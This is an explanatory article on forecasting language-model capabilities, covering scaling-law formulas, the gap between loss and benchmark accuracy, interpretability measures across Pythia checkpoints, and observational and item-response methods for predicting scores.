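# Forecasting AI capabilities from model internals and from behavioral trends

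## What is being forecast, and from what measurements?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating, before a model exists or before its training ends, which tasks it will complete and how reliably. Most forecasts extrapolate from behavior. Researchers plot prediction error, benchmark scores or the length of the tasks that models complete, fit a curve and extend it. A smaller group of researchers measures a model's internals, meaning its stored parameters and the numbers it computes while processing text, to find signs of abilities that do not yet show in the scores. Even an internal measurement that explains a great deal about a model is useful to a forecaster only if it improves a forecast based on the behavioral curve, which may already contain the same information.

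### Training and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions depend on its weights, adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. A large model has billions of weights, which start out random. At each training step, an algorithm takes a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly. As CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains, they specify the learning procedure and then test the trained model to find out what it can do. Forecasts are needed because developers can't determine these abilities from the design.

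The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token xᵢ that actually followed. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5% (a geometric average), and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a training run uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can use it to train a bigger model, to train on more text, or both. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, capability gains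 since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Pre-training loss measures neither, so a forecaster who relies on it alone now misses more of what drives progress than they would have a few years ago.

Most leading models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer updates it by adding to those numbers. The residual stream and the intermediate numbers inside each layer are the model's activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed once training ends. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head divides a total attention of one among that token and the earlier ones, then brings in information from each in proportion to its share.

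During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The Pythia models, an open family that researchers use to study training, have 154 each. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists them: the random starting point, ten early checkpoints up to step 512, then one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A change that takes 300 steps in the middle of the run can fall between two checkpoints, in which case studies that use them can't determine the order of events within it.

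### Scores, capabilities and emergence

The loss is an average over every token of a broad body of text, while a benchmark score counts successes on a fixed set of questions, often with no credit for near misses. The two can therefore change very differently as models grow. Loss improves with scale so regularly that researchers fit it with simple formulas called scaling laws. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares loss to a seasonal average and performance on a specific task to the weather on a particular day. Its example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

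Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) computed the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which small models scored close to chance. The loss was already improving at sizes where the usual scores stayed flat, but it did not predict the size at which those scores would rise sharply. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more general point that scaling laws forecast pre-training loss, which tracks usefulness across many tasks on average, but give little help in predicting when a specific skill will appear.

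For forecasting, a capability can be defined as a task or class of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate under stated conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on an occasion). A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent. CSET gives the example that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks without any further training. A forecast of "mathematical ability" can't be checked unless it specifies the prompt, the tools and the pass mark.

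In its older, broad sense, emergence means that the behavior of a whole is hard to work out from its parts. CSET remarks that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. Wei and colleagues used a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, describes this definition as the most used in the academic literature. Wei and colleagues had in mind abilities whose scores stay near chance up to some scale and are well above chance beyond it, and they held that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

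If unpredictability is part of the definition of emergence, no emergent ability can be successfully forecast. A clearer definition is the abrupt appearance of a capability as scale or training increases. This leaves open whether such jumps can be predicted, and how many of them would remain under a different scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues also give an example of how badly a flat stretch in performance can mislead. GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason, and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM, a Google model of the same general type as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the proposed architectural change.

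### Probes, features, superposition and circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a form, which it traces to Alain and Bengio (2016), that takes the dot product of each token's activation vector x with a learned vector w and averages the results to give one number per text. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, urges care in drawing conclusions from the information's presence alone.

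A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) built one for grammar in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They subtracted a model's activations on an ungrammatical sentence from its activations on a nearly identical grammatical one, averaged the difference over many pairs, and used the result to classify held-out sentences.

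Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as a significant obstacle for the field. Under superposition, a single neuron seldom corresponds cleanly to a single property, so a researcher who wants to track one feature over time first has to find the direction in the network's activations that represents it.

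A circuit is a set of model components that carries out one computation. To identify one, researchers intervene on components, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average over many other inputs, and check whether the model's behavior changes. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, researchers found a circuit for picking the right name in a sentence. Some of its heads carry candidate names toward the output, and others suppress the name that should not appear.

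### Three axes for a forecast

A forecaster extrapolates along some axis, and the published methods use three.

| Axis | One data point | Methods that work on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps within one run | One checkpoint | Most internal metrics: probes, circuits, the shape of the loss around the weights |
| Model size or compute, across runs | One finished model | Scaling laws for loss, benchmark scores against compute |
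| Calendar time, across released models | One release | Task length, best benchmark score to date |

Internal metrics suit the step axis because a researcher can follow one attention head in the same network from checkpoint to checkpoint. Behavior can also be measured at short intervals along this axis. Muckatira and colleagues trained small models (35 to 130 million parameters) for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and recorded when accuracy on five kinds of grammatical contrast reached 80%. Accuracy reached that threshold earlier on sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on sentences whose phrase had not, so a single grammatical skill can emerge at different steps for different sentences. The five contrasts were not a random sample, since the researchers kept only those where they could measure such a transition and dropped a sixth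 that showed no lag.

Measurements across model sizes lack this continuity because each point is a separate network with its own random start, and a head in one has no counterpart at the same position in another. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that does most to suppress the wrong name in Pythia models of three sizes. They found it in layer 8 of the 160-million-parameter model, layer 12 of the 410-million model and layer 11 of the 1-billion model. The head also differed between two separately trained copies of GPT-2. A warning signal based on one head in one run therefore can't simply be reused in another. Loss is comparable across models because it can be measured on the same text for each.

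Size curves also have limits, because the size at which a capability appears depends on the model family and how it was trained. In Wei and colleagues' data, GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic at about 2×10²² FLOP of training compute, while LaMDA, a Google model family, needed about 10²³. Chinchilla and Gopher, both from DeepMind, used about 5×10²³ FLOP each, but Chinchilla rose above chance on a wide range of exam subjects with 70 billion parameters, while Gopher needed 280 billion. Applying one family's threshold to another therefore requires a further assumption.

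The best-known measure for forecasting capabilities over calendar time is the time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR assigned each of 228 software tasks a length, the time a professional engineer takes to complete it, and each major model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. Compute, algorithms, post-training and the tools around the model can all change between two releases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) and assigns the rest to growth in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon's growth rate as proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half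 as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a formula that connects the size and calendar axes. It assumes that a task of n steps succeeds only if every step does, and that each step fails independently with probability ε. The longest task that a model completes at success rate q then has roughly n = ln(1/q)/ε steps, so halving the error per step doubles the horizon. If error also falls as a power of compute, and compute grows exponentially with time, the horizon grows exponentially too. These are all assumptions, and real steps are surely not independent, since an agent can notice a mistake and repair it, or carry it forward. The derivation is useful mainly because it shows how many assumptions are needed to turn a result about compute into a result about dates.

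### One skill in one training run

The 160-million-parameter Pythia model is a small-scale example of all of this. Dahiya and Blondin tested its checkpoints on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the sensible continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. They counted an answer as correct when the model gave Mary a higher probability than John, so guessing would score 50%.

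On a fixed sample of text from the training corpus, the loss fell at every measured checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.96 at step 3,000, 2.80 at step 5,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The typical probability on the right token therefore rose from about 2.4% to about 6.9%. Accuracy on the names started near chance, dropped to 31.7% at step 2,000, then climbed almost to 100%. In nine further runs with a different random seed, data order or starting weights, accuracy fell below chance every time, to 27.7% on average. The score does depend on how the model is tested. At step 2,000 its most probable next word was neither name on almost 99% of the prompts, so a test of what it would actually write would have shown neither skill at choosing between the names nor a tendency to choose the wrong one.

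At step 2,000, the head in layer 8 that later suppresses the repeated name put 0.0088 of its attention on the second mention of that name. That share rose to 0.849 at step 3,000 and 0.934 at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7% by copying only this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model.

Someone forecasting from the loss at step 2,000 would have predicted the loss correctly but learned nothing about the model's accuracy with names. Extending the accuracy curve from its first points would have predicted a further decline, when accuracy later rose. A comparison of finished models would have missed the dip, because the 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions all end near maximum accuracy. The model would not have appeared in a trend plotted by calendar date, since nobody draws a trend in hour-long software tasks from a network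 this small.

Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart cannot show that the head changed before accuracy did, although the size of the head's change makes the internal measurement look better at first. The head's reading was almost zero at step 2,000, and accuracy was already recovering by step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin also picked the head by testing the finished model, whereas a forecaster in the middle of the run would have had 144 heads to watch. Knowing the name circuit in GPT-2 Small would have helped, because the forecaster could have screened all 144 for the same attention pattern at each checkpoint. But that would have been a forecast only if the screening rule had been set before anyone saw how the run turned out.

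## How far ahead can training loss forecast a model's abilities?

A forecaster can fit a formula to the training loss of small runs and publish a prediction before a large run begins. Several such forecasts have come within 1% of the actual loss for runs that used a hundred times as much compute as the runs used to fit the formula. Forecasts of benchmark scores don't extend as far, and they work well on some tasks but fail badly on others.

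### Formulas for the loss

The basic scaling law gives the final loss L of a run as a function of its training compute C:

L(C) = E + k · C^(−a)

E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty. Researchers find E, k and a by fitting the formula to finished runs. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log k − a · log C, so the excess loss, L − E, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −a. The exponent a is usually small. If it were 0.1, halving the excess loss would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much compute. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms behind the power law, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes.

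Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found power laws for language models in model size, data and compute, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their joint law uses N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed budget should train a very large model on relatively little text and stop well before the loss levels off. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Researchers usually call their law the Chinchilla law, after the model that they built to test it:

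L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little text.

The one-variable formula can be derived from the joint law. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so for a fixed budget C a developer can replace D with C/(6N) and find the N that minimizes the loss. At that point αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)), and the excess loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The exponent a in the one-variable formula is therefore αβ/(α+β). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, which is Hoffmann and colleagues' rule that the two should double together. The one-variable formula holds only for runs that divide their compute optimally, and a run with too many parameters for its text ends with a higher loss than the formula predicts.

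The two groups' disagreement affected how much data models were trained on. GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two training tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule calls for about 20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier allocation was wrong because Kaplan's group extrapolated from early stages of training, before the models converged. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis that points to details of method, such as whether to count the embedding table among the parameters and whether to retune the training settings at each scale. These details have the most effect on small models, which are the ones forecasters fit their curves to.

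### How far the loss extrapolates

The Chinchilla law assumes that extra text helps at the same rate whatever the size of the model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the rate depends on size. Their replacement, Farseer, has the form

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) · D^(−A(N))

where U, B and A are each an exponential of a power of N, with nine fitted constants in all. They fitted it to a grid of smaller models and then predicted six runs outside the grid, including one of 25.1 billion parameters. The average relative error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla law with the same fitting data. (They measured loss in bits per character, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable.)

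These errors are small, but so are the improvements in loss from further training. The loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model fell by only 4.3% between steps 5,000 and 10,000. An error of 2.68% is more than half of that improvement, and an error of 0.50% is about a ninth of it. Each further doubling of training reduces loss by less, so an error of a given percentage matters more in larger runs.

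The best-designed test I know of comes from a pre-registered forecast.

Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from the open Delphi series, describes a forecast of final loss made before the series' largest run (25 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP). The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of its final loss. The approach also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a loss law to particle-physics models trained with less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, then predicts the losses of five later models trained with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The mean error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%.

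All of these forecasts kept the architecture, data and training recipe fixed while scale changed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted rival formulas to five published sets of language-model runs, holding out the tenth of each set that used the most compute. The Chinchilla law missed by about 2% on Hoffmann's and Farseer's data, but by about 9% on runs that repeated the same text several times. It cannot represent repetition because it uses D for both the tokens the model sees and the distinct tokens available. Bryant and Liu separate the two and add a term for overfitting, the rise in loss on new text when a model is too large for its data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 held-out comparisons across language and other domains. The Chinchilla law may therefore become less reliable if developers run short of fresh text, even where it has worked so far.

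Small training runs can also give misleading forecasts if they are poorly tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million, varying how many training configurations (learning rate and similar settings) they tried at each size. With 4 configurations they found no scaling law, with 64 they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, so poorly tuned small runs distort the slope of the fitted curve.

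### Why accuracy is harder to forecast

Marin forecast the loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but forecasts of its benchmark score were much less accurate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a standard accuracy law to the Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the largest model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, still left the forecast 12 points too low, because most of the smaller models score near zero. Giving them partial help on each problem brought the error within 3 points.

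A common alternative, described in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), is to fit loss against compute and then benchmark performance against loss, with separate constants for each benchmark and model family. This can work well for averages. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found a usable relation between loss and average performance over many tasks, but left individual tasks to future work. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a run at eight times the largest compute used in the fit matched the predicted curves for loss, the likelihood of correct answers, and CORE, an aggregate score.

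Scores on single tasks are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, more often than not, they follow no predictable law even with the training and validation data held fixed. Some scores rise and then fall, some show no trend, and some jump. In that work, Lourie and colleagues put the share of tasks that scale reliably as low as 39%. They also rely on a result that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if the pre-training data stay the same, even across architectures and tokenizers. Both findings can hold because, although loss may determine the score, a forecaster learns which score goes with which loss only from models that have already reached that loss, and there are none for a run that goes lower than any before it.

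*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) traces part of the irregularity to how multiple-choice questions are scored. The scoring program takes the probability the model gives each option, divides the right option's probability by the total for all the options, and marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, but the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model answers two four-option questions as follows.

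| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the right answer | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Total over the four options | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right answer's share | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Mark | Correct | Wrong |

The loss is the same on both questions, but the model gets only question 1 right. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer to 0.35 on both questions, lowering the loss to 1.05, but also raises one wrong option on question 1 from 0.10 to 0.40. It then gets both questions wrong, so accuracy drops from 50% to zero even though the loss on the right answers improved. The small Pythia model's dip on the name test was similar, since that test compared the right name with one specific wrong name.

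Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how often this matters, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and the model's result. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when they divided the right answer's probability by the total over the answer options, and fewer still did when they used accuracy. This last drop is partly an artifact of scoring each question as 0 or 1. A question that flips once from wrong to right a fifth of the way up the compute range has a rank correlation of only about 0.69, even though more compute never makes the result worse. This scoring can't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which occurs before any rounding to 0 or 1.

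They also found that the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit, did not restore the lost correlation, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. They suggest fitting a scaling law to each wrong option of each question. The probability on the wrong options tends to rise with the probability on the right one, but it can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right one. They leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such laws.

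### Forecasting accuracy anyway

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

The formula gives an S-shaped curve that approaches 100%. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted the formula on runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean absolute error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K. They argue that forecasting scores through the loss adds a second source of error, and in their comparison the direct fit extrapolated better. The method's inputs are the compute budget and past scores, so it uses no model internals. It also leaves out every run that scored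 less than 5 points above chance, which makes sense statistically but means that the forecast can begin only after the ability has started to appear.

Many useful tasks require a model to write out a solution. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasts for such tasks on Pythia models, using 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds for the checkpoint trained with the most compute (about 2×10²² FLOP), then repeated the forecast as they removed models from the fit, starting with those that used the most compute. Forecasts based on compute were useful as long as the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or about one and a half for k = 10,000.

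These forecasts are useful only in a loose sense. Whether the model had one attempt or 100, the error settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a true success rate of 5%, that means a forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%. A second version replaced compute with the probability that the model gives to a reference solution. Its fitted constants settled with models that used five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, and its forecasts were about as accurate. To use it before training the target model, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that model will give to the reference solution. Both versions rely on outputs and compute, not activations.

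The average loss discards information about which tokens the model has learned to predict. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) kept this information by training a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its past accuracies and the probabilities it gave to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. They trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then gave it the first 20% of each new run and used it to forecast the rest. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve that predicts accuracy from loss, even though they gave the conventional curve the true future loss.

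More informative for judging any new measurement is what happened when they removed inputs. I averaged nothing beyond their ten published task groups here:

The forecast had an error of 2.1 points with past accuracies alone, 1.8 with token-level probabilities added, and 2.8 with the average probability added instead. Adding the average made the forecast worse than using past accuracies alone on eight of the ten. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the score curve, and the token-level data added a modest gain. The inputs are again model outputs, and the horizon is short, a factor of five within a single run.

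Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress on tasks that a model can't yet solve. They feed the model an expert's written solution and record statistics about its predictions at each token, such as whether the expert's token is among its top five guesses, or how uncertain it is. Ten such statistics and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxy metrics. A model that never reaches the right answer by itself may still assign increasing probability to the expert's steps during training, so the metrics can change while the benchmark score stays flat. The metrics follow smooth power laws during training, and forecasts based on them reached about 18 times ahead in compute with roughly half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. They are calculated from next-token probabilities, which are model outputs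 rather than internals, but are much more detailed than a benchmark score.

With 80 metrics to choose from, some will fit past results by luck. Patel and colleagues measured this effect in a separate experiment, ranking 18 finished models on six hard benchmarks. The best combination of three metrics had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order when they chose it using all the scores, but 0.78 when they chose it on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. That is still far above the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text, but the test reused some of the models that had guided the choice, so the correlation on entirely new models could be lower.

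## What can be forecast from the benchmark scores of existing models?

Fitting the scaling laws described so far requires a series of models that differ only in scale. Few groups can afford to train such a series, and most open model families come in only three to five sizes. But developers have released hundreds of models, and many have scores on the same tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses such scores to forecast how well a model will do on a hard task from its results on easier ones.

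Compute alone predicts benchmark scores poorly across model families, as with GPT-3 and LaMDA on arithmetic. Ruan and colleagues assume that a few numbers, on scales that all families share, describe a model's abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
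2. Run a principal component analysis on it. This finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. A model's values on the first few sums are its capability scores, S.
3. Within each family, fit a straight line between S and the logarithm of compute: S = θ·log C + ν. Each family has its own θ and ν.
4. For a harder task with success rate p, fit ln(p/(1−p)) = α + β·S across all families, using only the weaker models, then apply the formula to stronger ones.

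The left side of the last formula is the log-odds of success. The formula makes p follow an S-shaped curve, which can look like a sudden jump if there are only a few models to plot.

Here is an invented example with two families, A and B, and a single component.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Math | Code | S | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-1 | 10²² | 30% | 20% | 20% | −30 | 1.8% |
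| A-2 | 10²³ | 40% | 30% | 25% | −15 | 7.6% |
| A-3 | 10²⁴ | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 26.9% |
| B-1 | 10²³ | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0 | 26.9% |
| B-2 | 10²⁴ | 60% | 50% | 35% | 15 | forecast: 62% |
| B-3 | 10²⁵ | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30 | forecast: 88% |

The average scores on the three benchmarks are 50%, 40% and 30%, and each model's differences from those averages are in the ratio 2:2:1. The component's weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are therefore 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A-1's score on the component is S = 2/3·(30−50) + 2/3·(20−40) + 1/3·(20−30) = −30. On the harder task, the log-odds of the four weaker models are −4, −2.5, −1 and −1, which fit −1 + 0.1·S exactly. The same formula gives B-2 log-odds of 0.5, a success rate of 62%. Compute alone would have been a poor basis for this forecast, because A-3 used as much compute as B-2 and succeeds only 27% of the time.

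The forecast for B-3 uses its scores on the three easier benchmarks, so B-3 must already exist. Forecasting an untrained B-4 with 10²⁶ FLOP requires extending family B's line to S = 45 and then applying the task formula, which gives 97%. That adds a second extrapolation and assumes that the developer doesn't change the recipe. Ruan and colleagues mainly test the easier case, where the strong model's benchmark scores are known. Such forecasts are still useful when the harder task is expensive or dangerous to run.

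### How well it predicts

Ruan and colleagues used the scores of 77 base models (models before post-training) from 21 families on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, math, code and truthfulness. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in scores. The first explained nearly 80% and is roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Within a family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

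For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formulas to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4×10²² FLOP) and predicted the other 30. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The scores followed smooth curves, and forecasts from the components had much lower error than forecasts from compute. On the two arithmetic tasks, many of the 47 models were already close to perfect, so Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value and removed a math benchmark from the inputs. The forecasts often worked when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, but like the direct fits of accuracy to compute, they need some models above chance.

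They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row, from models more than 10% behind it. I give this less weight than the emergent-task results because the held-out set was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. I find their later test more convincing. They published their formulas in May 2024, then checked them on 20 models released by September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the formulas predicted the new models' results accurately.

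Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured the prediction error in a harder test of whether new tasks depend on the same components as old ones. For each of 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, Kearns derived the components from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relation between those components and scores on the held-out subtask, using only the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%.

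Forecasts from the components had an average mean squared error of 1.47 in log-odds, against 3.56 for a formula that used only model size, and they were more accurate on all 19 subtasks. On the median subtask the error was 0.68, so a typical miss was about 0.8. Ignoring guessing, a miss of that size means forecasting 30% or 70% when the true success rate is 50%. Two subtasks, Temporal Sequences and Web of Lies, account for more than half of the total error. Kearns's own model, which estimates abilities differently, had an average error of 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and it did badly on the same two subtasks.

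Most new tasks load loosely on the old factors, and a few hardly load on them. An internal metric could help most on tasks like those two. It could help much less if it only separated strong models from weak ones, because the first component already does that. Kearns argues that this component is largely a proxy for model size. It must also capture something else, because size was a much worse predictor, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

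### The best score for a given compute budget

Most models that people use have been through post-training, which can change a score a great deal without changing pre-training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore forecast the score that the best post-trained models reach at each level of compute. Their data cover about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary:

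q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), and the other letters are fitted constants. To place 98% of models below the boundary, they penalize a prediction that is too low 49 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on the hardest level of MATH and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

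To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided models from a public leaderboard into four successive periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary on each period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a line that is much too high can never miss by more than two points, as no more than 100% of models can lie below it. If the line is too low, a two-point miss means that twice as many models as expected beat it. A comparison with a flat line that ignores compute is more informative. Across all six benchmarks and within separate ranges of compute, the S-shaped boundary missed its target share by 2.2 points on average, and the flat line by 3.6. So compute helps, but the flat line also does fairly well by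 this measure. The tests also stayed within the range of compute in the fitting data, so they show how stable the relation is from one quarter to the next but don't test extrapolation to larger models.

Zhang and colleagues then evaluated another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, that were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions in math. In a separate fit by parameter count and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on hard MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. Some of this may be due to developers training models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute. Even so, a forecaster who assumed a fixed relation between size and math scores would have been badly wrong.

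Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis. Three components explained about 95% of the variation, much as Ruan and colleagues had found, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had reported that the smaller components generally rise with compute too. They studied base models within one family, whereas Zhang and colleagues pooled post-trained models from many, and post-training probably obscures the relation. If so, compute can be used to forecast a released model's overall level but is little help in predicting whether it will be unusually good at code.

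### One scale for all benchmarks

A table like the one above needs nearly every model to have taken nearly every test. Over several years that is impossible, because old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop running them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with a formula adapted from item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing people who took different exams:

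score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has α = 2 and D = 1, a model with C = 1.5 scores σ(2 × (1.5 − 1)) = σ(1), or 73%. On a harder benchmark with the same α and D = 2, it would score 27%. A second model that took only the harder benchmark and scored 50% must have C = 2, so the two models can be compared even though they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues fitted these parameters for 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

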